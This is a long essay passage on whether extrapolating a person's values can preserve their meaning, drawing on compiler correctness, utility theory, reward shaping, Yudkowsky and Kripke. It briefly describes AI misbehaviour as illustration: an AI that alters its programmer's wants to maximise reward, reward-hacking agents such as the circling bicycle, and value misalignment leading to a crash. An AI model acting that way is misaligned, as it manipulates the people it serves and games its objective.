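Full abstraction does not guarantee security either. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2018) show in *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* that, even together with correctness for combined parts, it does not imply the weakest of their security criteria. One of these criteria is that if a part never does a certain dangerous thing, whatever code surrounds it, it still never does so after compilation. For other purposes full abstraction is too strict, because a compiler cannot realistically hide every difference between equivalent programs from an attacker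 who can measure things like timing. They conclude that no single criterion suits everyone. Their strongest criterion does imply full abstraction, and *Misquoted No More* (2026) proves that a translation of programs written in the verification language F* meets this criterion.

*Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) points out a security problem with ordinary refinement. Suppose a source program may print either 0 or 1, whatever the user's password is. A compiled program that prints the first bit of the password does nothing the source forbids, because each output is 0 or 1, but it leaks that bit. Refinement misses the leak because it checks each run separately, and detecting the leak requires comparing runs with different passwords. Similarly, if Fred is indifferent between two careers, a procedure could always pick the one more profitable to the procedure's owner and stay within what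 Fred allows.

### Bowman's argument about intent

William Bowman, who works on programming languages, thinks that the search for the right correctness theorem rests on a mistake. Bowman (2025), in *The Ethical Compiler*, starts from the is-ought gap, the problem in moral philosophy that no set of facts implies, by itself, what ought to be the case. His argument has five steps:

1. The facts about a program never settle what it ought to do. "Ought", as Bowman uses it, covers what a person values, believes and intends, and whatever follows from these by logic. A compiler may discover that an expression is a truth value, but not that the programmer meant it to be one.
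2. What a compiler ought to preserve therefore depends on the programmer. Whole-program correctness may be enough for someone who writes only complete programs and doesn't care about security. It isn't enough for someone who believes that their code must run in constant time.
3. A compiler should preserve intent, so that whatever ought to be true of the source ought to be true of the compiled program.
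4. Programmers must therefore be able to state their intent, and the language must make it possible to fulfill.
5. The compiler should never infer what ought to be from what is.

Step 4 has two parts because neither alone would protect the password. D'Silva and colleagues propose two keywords, `secure` for code in which writes to memory matter even if nothing reads them, and `lockstep` for code whose timing matters. Bowman approves, but observes that a keyword is useless while C's semantics treats the programs with and without the erasure as the same. A richer semantics alone is not enough either, because it would not specify which dead stores the programmer cares about. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a practical tool of this kind, an instruction that lets programmers mark a choice between two values so that the compiler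 does not turn it into a branch.

Stated intent also has to be translated when a program is compiled. *Preserving Separation Logic Specifications through Compilation* (Abate, Liotati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that adds 1 to x, with a specification that says so and implies that other variables do not change. The compiled code has no x, only a memory cell that holds its value, and it uses two registers for the calculation. Ordinary compiler correctness relates the behavior of the two programs but does not supply a specification for the compiled one. Abate and colleagues prove for a small compiler that such specifications carry over to the compiled code, once a statement that the code may use the registers is added to them.

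In defense of step 5, Bowman cites type inference, in which a compiler infers what kind of value each expression has. This can show that a program is internally consistent, but not that it is the program its author meant to write. He therefore rejects another proposal by D'Silva and colleagues, that tools could automatically find security-critical code by looking for telltale patterns or calls to security libraries. He accepts inference about what is true of the code, as long as someone then compares the result with what the programmer has said should be true.

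Bowman also cites a result about computational difficulty, but it gives weaker support. According to *Securing a Compiler Transformation* (2016), no algorithm can decide in general whether deleting dead stores has introduced a new leak. That result concerns a property of the program, so it isn't evidence about whether we can find out what a programmer wants. The same paper gives an efficient way to delete dead stores without introducing leaks, and it works without determining what the programmer intended.

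### Whether extrapolation needs the forbidden inference

Bowman writes about programmers and compilers, and does not discuss extrapolating values. If his rule applied to values, it would seem to rule out extrapolating them. Nobody has written down everything they value, so an extrapolation has to infer much of it from other evidence.

Even a strict reading allows the simplest case. Fred has said he wants the diamond, and the diamond is in box B, so it follows that he wants box B. Bowman counts what follows logically from someone's intentions as part of what ought to be. The same reasoning applies to cryptographic code written before anyone knew about timing attacks. The programmers stated no requirement about timing, but they wanted the key to stay secret, and given what people later learned, this implies that timing must not reveal it. In both cases one of the premises is already an "ought",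 so the inference does not cross the is-ought gap.

Other cases have no stated premise. For example, the hunter-gatherer Fred lacks the words to express his objection to the paperclip machine. Bowman could reply that stating an intent is an act, like making a promise, and that no amount of evidence about a person constitutes a promise. This reply is plausible for a programmer, who can write another line of code, but much less plausible for values in general, because people value many things they have never declared.

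The is-ought gap doesn't rule out inference here either. On Bowman's own account, what ought to be depends on what somebody values and intends. Whether a programmer wants the password erased is a fact about the programmer, and other facts can be evidence for it. Someone who overwrites an array named `pwd` with zeros just before the function ends very probably wants the password gone. The code doesn't prove this, since another programmer might have left an identical line by accident. So Bowman's examples establish that a program alone does not determine its author's intent.

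His argument does rule out one kind of inference. If a compiler infers a specification from a program and then checks the program against that specification, the program will always pass. Likewise, if we infer Fred's values from his choices on the assumption that he always chooses what he wants, his request for box A can't be a mistake. To find a mistake, we need evidence of what he wants other than the choice itself, such as his remark about the diamond or his disappointment when he opens the box.

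Such evidence doesn't settle what to do when it conflicts with the choice. Bowman praises the programming language Racket for its error messages, which report what happened, what the programmer's stated contract required, and which part of the program is to blame if the contract is correct. But the contract is also code, so the error may be there instead. In the case of Steve, somebody has to decide whether to treat Fred's plan or his moral belief as the contract.

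An inferred specification can also be wrong, and a proof that the extrapolation satisfies it would not reveal the error. In the password case, a compiler that is unsure whether an erasure was wanted can safely keep it, because an unwanted erasure only slows the program slightly, while deleting a wanted one may leak a password. An extrapolation of everything a person values will rarely have such a safe default. Independent evidence also becomes harder to get as the extrapolation goes further. Today's Fred can confirm that he was after the diamond, but the hunter-gatherer can't confirm a design for an AI. An educated version of him could, but the extrapolation would have produced that version, so his approval would not be independent evidence that the extrapolation was right.

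## What could count as the meaning of a person's values

Even with a complete readout of Fred's brain, somebody would have to decide which facts about him an extrapolation must keep the same. Several choices are possible, and they lead to different conclusions about whether the extrapolation that turns Fred against killing Steve preserves the meaning of his values.

### The general condition

Let v be a person's value-state, meaning everything they want, believe and approve of at one time. Choose a map m that assigns a meaning, m(v), to each value-state. An extrapolation E turns v into a new value-state, E(v). It preserves meaning if, for every v,

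m(E(v)) = m(v)

If meanings are sets, such as the set of options that a person's values permit, there is also a weaker condition, refinement:

m(E(v)) ⊆ m(v), with m(E(v)) not empty

If Fred likes two careers equally, an extrapolation that settles on one of them satisfies refinement but not equality. The set of permitted options has to keep at least one member, because otherwise an extrapolation could satisfy refinement by forbidding Fred everything.

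The closest published formalism is in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022). They study AI systems that learn what people want from data such as their behavior, and they don't discuss extrapolation. They represent what someone wants as a reward function R, which gives a number to each step the person might take. Then they choose a function f that computes something from R, such as the best course of action, and ask which transformations of R leave f(R) the same. They compare two such functions by calling f "no more ambiguous" than g if reward functions that give the same result under f always give the same result under g. Similarly, fewer extrapolations preserve meaning under a map m that draws finer distinctions between value-states.

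The condition is useless at both extremes. If every value-state has the same meaning, every extrapolation passes, including the potted plant. If the meaning of a value-state is the value-state itself, only an extrapolation that changes nothing passes.

### Choices

Suppose the meaning of Fred's values is the exact list of choices he would make, as he is now, in every situation. Then any correction that changes what he does also changes the meaning, so switching to box B and sparing Steve would both change it.

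One could instead list what Fred would choose given what he knows. He takes box A if he learns nothing more and box B if he learns that the diamond is in B. Telling him where the diamond is leaves the list unchanged and only determines which entry applies.

But the list needs a rule for which conditions it may include. "If Fred hated Steve less, he would spare him" is as true of today's Fred as "if Fred knew where the diamond was, he would take box B". If the list includes the statement about hatred, an extrapolation that reduces the hatred preserves meaning. Without a restriction on conditions, every other procedure would preserve meaning too, because there is always a true statement about what Fred would choose after undergoing it, even if a stranger rewired his brain to make him collect paperclips. Allowing only new information as a condition rules out the rewiring. It also comes close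 to the more familiar approach of separating a person's beliefs from their preferences and holding only the preferences fixed.

### Preferences and utility

A person's preferences can be a plain ranking of outcomes, or they can also cover gambles over those outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences over gambles are complete and meet a few consistency conditions, a utility function u represents them, meaning that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of a gamble's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Skalse and colleagues describe this as an invariance, since replacing u with a·u + b, where a is greater than zero, leaves the preferences unchanged, and no other transformation of u does.

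Changing u to a·u + b changes the expected utility of every gamble in the same way, so the ranking of gambles stays the same, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't affect which of two days is warmer. Other transformations don't preserve the ranking, because it depends on the relative spacing between the outcomes' utilities. Suppose Fred prefers a diamond to a ruby and a ruby to nothing, and is indifferent between a certain ruby and a 60% chance of a diamond. If the diamond has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the ruby must have utility 0.6. Squaring these numbers would keep the three outcomes in order but lower the ruby to 0.36, and a person with those utilities would prefer the gamble to the ruby.

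If this is what Fred's values mean, an extrapolation has to keep u the same, except for its scale and zero point. It can change his beliefs, his plans and any choices that depend on them.

### The diamond in numbers

Say Fred thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the diamond is in box A and a 0.3 probability that it is in box B. A diamond has utility 1 for him and an empty box has utility 0.

- Box A has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.
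- Box B has expected utility 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

He asks for box A. Once he learns that the diamond is in box B, the expected utilities become 0 and 1, and he asks for box B, although his utility function hasn't changed. He will switch as soon as his probability for box A drops below 0.5, so he doesn't need to be certain. If a friend who is right nine times out of ten tells him the diamond is in box B, his probability for box A falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21.

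In the notation above, Fred's value-state is a pair (p, u) of probabilities and utilities, and its meaning is u up to scale and zero point. The extrapolation replaces p with better probabilities and leaves u unchanged, so it preserves meaning for any p and u. The potted plant fails this test. So does the procedure that reverses all of Fred's desires, since −u is not a positive multiple of u plus a constant unless Fred is indifferent to everything.

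Decision theory allows this kind of correction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, expected utility theorists often take the probabilities to be the person's own degrees of belief, but the formalism also allows objective chances or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. An extrapolation can therefore combine Fred's utilities with better probabilities than his own.

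The proof assumes that Fred's beliefs can be cleanly separated from his desires. A second Fred might think the diamond is cursed, give it utility −1, and believe there is only a 0.3 probability that it is in box A and a 0.7 probability that it is in box B. For him, box A has expected utility −0.3 and box B has −0.7, so he asks for box A too. When both learn that the diamond is in box B, the first Fred switches to box B and the second still asks for box A. Someone who knew only that Fred had asked for box A could not tell which Fred they were helping. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives an everyday example in which Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can.

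Observing more of a person's choices may not be enough to separate their beliefs from their values. Steele and Stefánsson (2025) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that in the version of decision theory whose central theorem Ethan Bolker proved, a person's preferences do not determine a single probability function to represent their beliefs. People also reason badly, which makes the separation even harder in practice.

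Another assumption is that Fred already understands the outcomes he assigns utilities to. He knows what a diamond is and would recognize one, but the hunter-gatherer Fred does not assign a utility to "a solar system full of paperclips" under that description.

The outcomes also have to be ends, not means. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes, in expectation, to other outcomes she cares about. Suppose avoiding the flu is worth 1 to her, catching it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine will raise her chance of avoiding it from 0.8 to 0.95. If she doesn't value the vaccination for itself, it is worth 0.15 to her. If she then learns that she is already immune, it is worth nothing to her. An extrapolation that had to preserve the value she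 puts on vaccination could not make that correction. It should preserve the value she puts on avoiding the flu, but a utility function doesn't show which of the two she values for the sake of the other.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help a man smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes it will hardly affect his health. If his utility function is the meaning of his values, correcting the belief preserves those values, and what he values already counts against smoking. But that doesn't settle whether anyone should act on it while he is asking for a cigarette.

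### The plan to kill Steve in numbers

Whether the case of Steve resembles the diamond depends on numbers that Yudkowsky doesn't give. Suppose Fred's hatred adds 5 to the utility of killing Steve, and his moral belief subtracts some amount from the utility of any killing done out of hatred. Fred thinks he is protecting people, so he doesn't apply that belief to his plan.

If the moral belief subtracts 8, Fred drops the plan once he learns his true motive, because the plan has utility 5 − 8 = −3, compared with 0 for leaving Steve alone. His utility function is the same as before, provided the outcomes it covers include the motive for a killing as well as the death. The extrapolation has corrected a belief, as with the boxes, although this belief is about Fred himself.

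If the moral belief subtracts only 3, Fred still prefers to kill Steve after learning the truth, by 5 − 3 = 2. The extrapolation can then reach the result Yudkowsky wants only by changing a desire. If it lowers the hatred from 5 to 1, killing Steve has utility 1 − 3 = −2, so Fred now prefers to spare him. Changing the scale or zero point of a utility function cannot reverse a preference, so the extrapolation has not preserved Fred's utility function.

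Yudkowsky's text supports the reading in which a desire changes. He gets his result by "extrapolating the result of diminishing Fred's hatred" and classifies it as a medium-distance volition. He also suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would regard Fred's regret afterwards as analogous to his regret over the empty box. But with the empty box, Fred regrets his choice by the same values he had when he made it, whereas the reformed Fred judges the plan with less hatred than he had before. If Fred had removed his moral belief instead, he might have regretted sparing Steve.

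### Rewards and optimal behavior

Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error, offers a similar candidate for choices made over many steps. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state of the world. A reward function assigns a reward to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The optimal policies are those with the highest expected total of these discounted rewards. One could say that two reward functions have the same meaning if they have the same optimal policies.

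Under this definition the rewards themselves can change a great deal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show that one can give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policies stay the same for any choice of Φ, within some limits. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains why and gives the limits. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so all but the first and last terms cancel. After T steps, the added rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. If a task ends, the potential at the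 end must not depend on the agent's last action. Setting it to zero at every end point ensures this.

Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small example without discounting. A bicycle has four positions in a row and then a goal. Moving forward or back costs 1, except that the last move, into the goal, earns 100. To speed up learning, someone adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move before the last. The alternative is to give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9, so that each forward move before the last gains 3 and each backward move loses 3. The totals from the first position are:

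| Route | Original rewards | With the bonus | With the potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step back along the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten steps back along the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

Every step back increases the total under the bonus, so the bicycle does best by never arriving. The potentials add exactly 9 to every route, so the straight route remains the best. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding toward a goal without penalizing it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

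Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse result, that without assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards can make the wrong policy optimal, except multiplying them all by a positive number.

Such assumptions matter because optimal policies depend on facts about the world. In the actual world, where the diamond is in box B, Fred's rewards already make taking box B optimal, so the extrapolation to box B preserves their meaning. But if the comparison covers only one environment, changes that alter the meaning may also pass. Suppose a machine delivers a ruby or a pebble, each with probability 0.5. One person values the ruby at 1 and the pebble at 0, while another has the opposite values. Both expect 0.5 from the machine and would rather use it than walk away with something worth 0.3 to them. If the chance of a ruby rises to 0.9, the first person expects 0.9 and still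 uses the machine, but the second expects 0.1 and walks away.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Two reward functions can match in one environment and then, in another, differ without limit on every action whose possible results have different probabilities there. The proof relies on rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to, as with the ruby and the pebble. Extrapolation faces this problem because years of education would give Fred options he doesn't have today. The obvious remedy is to require the same optimal policies in every environment. By the converse theorem, the reward functions can then differ only by positive scaling and potentials. This is close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. Skalse and colleagues show that changing the scale and zero point of the total reward corresponds to scaling the individual rewards and adding potentials that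 are equal at all starting states. They set aside steps that the agent can never reach.

We also can't learn how someone ranks their other options from their optimal policies alone. If Fred can have a diamond, a ruby or nothing, the diamond is optimal whether his utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0 or 1, 0 and 0.6. The difference affects his best choice only if the diamond is unavailable. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore distinguish having the same optimal policies from ranking all policies in the same order in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that, for a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when we can turn one function into the other by positive scaling, potentials, and shifting reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. The ranking seems the better choice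 for people, who seldom act optimally.

Numerical closeness between reward functions is a poor guide to whether an extrapolation is acceptable. Skalse and Abate point out that multiplying a reward function by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number gives two reward functions that are almost equal but rank all policies in opposite orders. They construct better measures of distance, under which a small distance guarantees that little is lost by optimizing one reward function in place of the other.

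Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* how much damage one error can do. In their example, an AI controls two railway switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which makes two trains crash. The AI has the same values, except that it values the crash at 1. The more powerful the AI, the more likely the crash. Their model has finitely many outcomes. If people differ in how they value these outcomes and consider none of them perfect, any tolerance for error in the AI's values that is wide enough to allow a single wrong value also allows some set of values that leads to the worst outcome.

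In Steve's case, defining the meaning of Fred's values by rewards gives the same answer as defining it by utilities. If killing Steve is optimal under Fred's original rewards and sparing him is optimal under the extrapolated ones, the extrapolation has not preserved their meaning. Without discounting, a meaning-preserving extrapolation could remove the thrill Fred gets from preparing to kill Steve if it made the killing itself more satisfying by the same amount, but Fred would be just as determined to kill him.

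### What value words refer to

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are too thin to capture what people value. A preference ranks one option above another without giving a reason. Words such as "helpful", "honest" and "healthy" have more content, since they describe something as well as praising it. Applying them can take a lot of work. To judge whether an action was helpful, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the action helped them do it. In the paper's proposed model, people evaluate their options by several such concepts, weigh the results against each other where they can, and then decide.

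This suggests taking the meaning of Fred's values to be what his value words refer to. An extrapolation could then change his beliefs about which things are helpful or honest, and all the preferences that follow from those beliefs, but it could not change what counts as helpful or honest. The diamond case is easy on this view, because Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", and that phrase referred to box B whatever he believed.

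The extrapolation that spares Steve also passes. Fred holds that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he plans to kill out of hatred, so his plan is of a kind he already condemns. This is true even if his hatred is stronger than his moral belief, because strength doesn't affect what a word refers to. But the extrapolation passes so easily only because hatred isn't a value word. Fred's moral belief counts because he can state it, while his hatred doesn't count. Few people will mind that here, but in other cases the same rule would favor principles a person can recite over attachments they have never put into words.

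Words can also fail to refer to anything. Yudkowsky's Fred hopes to become "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. No such beings exist, but Yudkowsky expects Fred's wish to be free of hatred to survive extrapolation, and this seems right. If reference were all that mattered, an extrapolation would have nothing to preserve here. The wish survives because of Fred's reasons for wanting to be such a being, and the phrase doesn't refer to those reasons.

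Moral words also raise the question of what determines their reference. If "wrong" refers to whatever the extrapolated Fred would call wrong, every extrapolation counts as preserving meaning, because whatever the resulting Fred calls wrong is wrong by definition. If it refers to whatever Fred's people call wrong, he can't come to disagree with them about what is wrong without changing what he means by the word.

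### The standards by which a person revises their values

Another defense of sparing Steve is that Fred himself wants to hate less. Yudkowsky gives such wishes priority and distinguishes the human, what we are, from the "humane", what we wish we were. The meaning of Fred's values would then lie in the standards he uses to endorse or reject changes to them.

It isn't enough for the standards to stay the same. An extrapolation could leave them alone and replace Fred's desire for diamonds with a desire for coal. The changes also have to be ones that he endorses. To express this, let reach(v) be the set of value-states that Fred can get to from v by any number of steps, each of which he endorses at the time, and count v itself as reachable in zero steps. Take reach(v) as the meaning of v. Then for any value-state w,

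w is in reach(v) ⟺ reach(w) ⊆ reach(v)

If Fred can get from v to w, he can also get from v to anything he can reach from w. Conversely, w is always in reach(w), so if reach(w) is part of reach(v), then w is in reach(v). An extrapolation is therefore a refinement exactly when a chain of endorsed steps leads to its result. Requiring reach(w) to equal reach(v) would be too strict, because Fred would also have to be able to get back from w to v, and few people who have outgrown a hatred would endorse returning to it.

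Turning Fred into a potted plant fails the condition because he would not endorse it. A procedure that gave him new desires and made him delight in them would also fail, unless a chain of steps he endorsed beforehand led to them. However, the condition compares value-states, not the routes between them, so the result would pass if a surgeon secretly gave Fred the values he could have reached by reflection. Anyone who objects to the surgeon must either include Fred's history in his value-state or object on other grounds.

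In the diamond example, whether the extrapolation passes depends on how Fred feels about being corrected. It passes if he is willing to hear where the diamond is. Yudkowsky also imagines a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky describes this second Fred's volition as muddled. Telling him the truth would preserve his utility function, but if his refusal counts as a standard, he does not endorse being told.

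What happens to Steve depends on which standards Fred has. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred hopes to stop hating and has no competing ideal, so he endorses a reduction in his hatred, and the extrapolation passes even where it changes his utility function. But suppose Fred also believes, as his people teach, that a man should harden himself against pity. He might then endorse losing his moral scruple as readily as losing his hatred. A Fred who kills Steve without remorse and a Fred who is horrified by the idea would both be refinements of the present Fred.

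## Values as a computation that a person carries out imperfectly

A compiler receives its source program as a text file, but nobody has such a file for Fred's values. Anyone who wanted to extrapolate them would first have to work them out from his behavior or his brain, and decide which of his choices express his values and which are mistakes. In his 2008 essay *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky argues that when people wonder what is right, they are asking a fixed question, which their brains answer imperfectly.

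### Two calculators

Yudkowsky starts with an AI instructed to do what its programmer wants. Its utility function gives 20 points if the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X, and 60 points if the programmer strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y. If X is hard to make and Y is iron atoms, the AI does best by altering the programmer to want iron and producing a lot of it. A rule against altering the programmer would also stop the AI from talking to them, because talking to people changes them. A rule against particular kinds of alteration would leave the AI with a motive to find other kinds.

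Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first works out what 2 + 3 is, and the second works out what it will itself display. The first can make a mistake, since only 5 is correct, but the second can't, because any number it displays is the correct answer. The AI with the iron atoms is like the second calculator. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first, because they ask how to keep their friends from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, and perhaps a thousand other things, rather than what they will end up deciding.

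People can't write this question down. Yudkowsky imagines a clever calculator that can't inspect its own transistors and wants to build an AI that will give the right answers. The calculator would want the AI to read the question from those transistors and answer it. He says he was still working out parts of how to do this.

If the meaning of Fred's values is the question he is asking, an extrapolation preserves meaning when it leaves him with better answers to the same question. This criterion allows larger changes than keeping his utility function the same. Yudkowsky accepts that moral arguments can change what people ultimately want, and even what they count as a moral argument, as long as the changes develop from the same starting point. The criterion still rules out an extrapolation that sets its own standard, as the second calculator does.

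The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether, for Yudkowsky, "I should X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky says it doesn't. On his view, what a person would do if fully informed could be good evidence of what they should do, just as a reliable calculator's display is good evidence of a sum. But the fact that they would do it wouldn't make it right, so even a fully informed person could be wrong.

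### When a calculator is wrong

In a follow-up, Yudkowsky asks what it means for a calculator to make an error. Most calculators show 1957 for 19 times 103. Suppose a cosmic ray hits a transistor in one of them, and it shows 1959. Every particle in it has obeyed the laws of physics, so why call the answer wrong and not just different?

He answers that we had a particular computation in mind and believed that the calculator carried it out. We use that belief to predict what other calculators will show and how many pebbles are in a 19-by-103 rectangle. The damaged calculator departs from that computation. No particular calculator is the standard. If each of a hundred calculators has a 10% chance of error, about ninety will show 1957. Their agreement is excellent evidence that the product is 1957, but it doesn't make the product 1957.

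People can make moral discoveries in a similar way. In Yudkowsky's example, someone sees a slave being whipped and doesn't immediately think that slavery is wrong. At home they imagine themselves in the slave's place and conclude that it is wrong. They have worked this out from what they already had, without observing anything new, just as someone can work out the number of pebbles without counting them.

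One reader pointed out that we can check a calculator by counting pebbles, but we can only check our moral judgments against those of other people, who may all have the same fault. This makes moral errors harder to find, but they could still exist.

### Which computation?

The philosopher Richard Chappell raised a more basic objection in the comments. Suppose Bob and Sally disagree about what is right. They may be asking the same question, in which case at least one of them has miscalculated, or they may be correctly answering different questions. Chappell asked what facts about them determine which of these is the case. Another commenter answered that the question a person is asking is whatever computation their brain performs when they think about what they should do. Chappell replied that the same problem arises for the computation, because which computation a brain performs depends on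 how we abstract from its physical details and idealize them.

We can describe the damaged calculator as a multiplying device with a fault, or as a device that perfectly computes a slightly different function, which equals multiplication except that 19 and 103 give 1959. Both descriptions fit its physical behavior. We prefer the first because we know what its makers intended, but Fred has no makers whose intentions we could use to choose between descriptions of him. His hatred of Steve could be a fault in a computation that condemns killing out of hatred, or his moral belief could be a fault in a computation that approves of such killing.

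A third commenter suggested a test for miscalculation, which is whether people correct themselves when someone shows them the mistake. Chappell doubted this because different ways of correcting Bob might lead him to different conclusions, and he would then stick to whichever one he reached. Chappell also objected that the test seems to make it impossible to be stubbornly wrong, because anyone who stops responding to arguments would count as calculating perfectly.

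### Plus and quus

Chappell's objection resembles a famous puzzle from Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets it out in detail. Imagine that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A skeptic says that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a function called quus:

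x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57  
x quus y = 5, otherwise

The skeptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125 and grants that you remember your past perfectly, but questions whether you meant the sum. Everything you have calculated so far fits both functions. You might reply that you learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. But you have only counted a limited number of marbles, so the skeptic can say that by "count" you meant something equally strange.

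The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three problems with the natural reply that you mean plus because you are disposed to give sums as answers. First, people's dispositions are finite, so they don't distinguish addition from a function that differs only for numbers too large for anyone to think about. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 for 19 + 19, and if his dispositions determined what he meant, he would mean a function for which 28 is correct. Third, meaning is supposed to determine what people should answer, but dispositions only concern what they would answer.

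The obvious remedy is to consider what people would answer under better conditions, as extrapolation does. Kripke's skeptic objects that we have no idea what you would say if your brain had enough extra matter to add enormous numbers. You might go insane, or start following a rule like quus. The philosopher Simon Blackburn compares such dispositions to a glass's disposition to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, which it has even though we can't get it there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass could be physically the same on Alpha Centauri, but a person with a brain the size of the universe would be very different from any actual human. You would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't show that you have the potential to become world champion.

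Boghossian's reply about arithmetic also applies to an extrapolation that gives Fred vastly greater powers of thought. As with the educated hunter-gatherer, what Fred would say afterwards can't show that the change was faithful to him.

Jared Warren proposes a more modest idealization that doesn't require giant brains. He suggests that people mean addition if they reliably give sums when they are clearheaded (not drunk or exhausted, for example). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clearheaded person might mean some other function and reliably get it wrong. Kripke also rejects an appeal to machines, since we can only tell that an adding machine has broken down if we already know what it was supposed to compute. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (Stabler, 1987) argues that a small addition to the standard account of physical computation avoids this circularity.

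David Lewis answers that some interpretations are more natural than others. Adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get large, whereas quadding is doing something different, so people mean addition unless something about them favors quaddition. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Lewis measures how natural a property is by the length of its shortest definition in perfectly natural terms, and weighs naturalness against how well an interpretation fits the facts about a speaker. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.

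Even if it can, it may not help much with values. Addition is simple, so a preference for simple interpretations favors it. But Yudkowsky thinks the question people ask about right and wrong is extremely complicated and has no simple approximation. If we gave naturalness too much weight, we would have to accept the theory that Fred wants only pleasure and miscalculates whenever he seems to want anything else, because that theory is simpler than any plausible account of his values.

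### Splitting behavior into wants and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a formal version of the problem. They represent a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's rationality and irrationality, including false beliefs. An observer who knows the policy π has to find a pair with

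p(R) = π

Many pairs satisfy this. Suppose that Fred faces only three situations, and that we know what he does in each. He asks for box A, he plans to kill Steve, and he eats when he is hungry. Here are three sets of rewards that fit this behavior:

| What Fred does | Rewards if he is a maximizer | Rewards if he is a minimizer | Rewards if he has no preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for box A | A: 1, B: 0 | A: −1, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
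| Plans to kill Steve | Kill: 1, spare: 0 | Kill: −1, spare: 0 | Kill: 0, spare: 0 |
| Eats when hungry | Eat: 1, go without: 0 | Eat: −1, go without: 0 | Eat: 0, go without: 0 |

Three other versions of Fred behave exactly like the one who wants a diamond and is wrong about where it is. The maximizer always picks the action with the highest reward, so he never makes a mistake, while the minimizer always picks the lowest, so everything he does is a mistake. The third Fred has a planner that ignores rewards and produces the same three actions regardless of what he wants.

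An AI that thought Fred was a maximizer would give him box A, feed him and help him kill Steve. If it thought he was a minimizer, it would give him box B, protect Steve and let Fred starve. If it thought he had no preferences, it would have no reason to do anything for him. More observation can't help it choose, because it already knows all of his behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone doesn't rule out any reward function. For any policy, there is a planner that produces that policy from every reward function. Fred's behavior is therefore consistent with his wanting nothing but paperclips and having a planner that turns this desire into what he actually does.

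Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. For any pair (p, R) that fits the policy, applying p to R gives π, which takes only a short extra program:

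K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

A short program can also build each of the three pairs in the table from π. For example, the maximizer's rewards are 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else. So for each of these pairs,

K(pair in the table) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

Together, these inequalities mean that no pair that fits Fred's behavior can be much simpler than the pairs in the table. Any pair (p, R) also has a mirror image, in which the rewards have the opposite sign and the planner reverses them before using them. The two reversals cancel, so the mirror image fits the same behavior and is about as complex. Even if we had found Fred's true values, simplicity would give us little reason to prefer them to their opposite.

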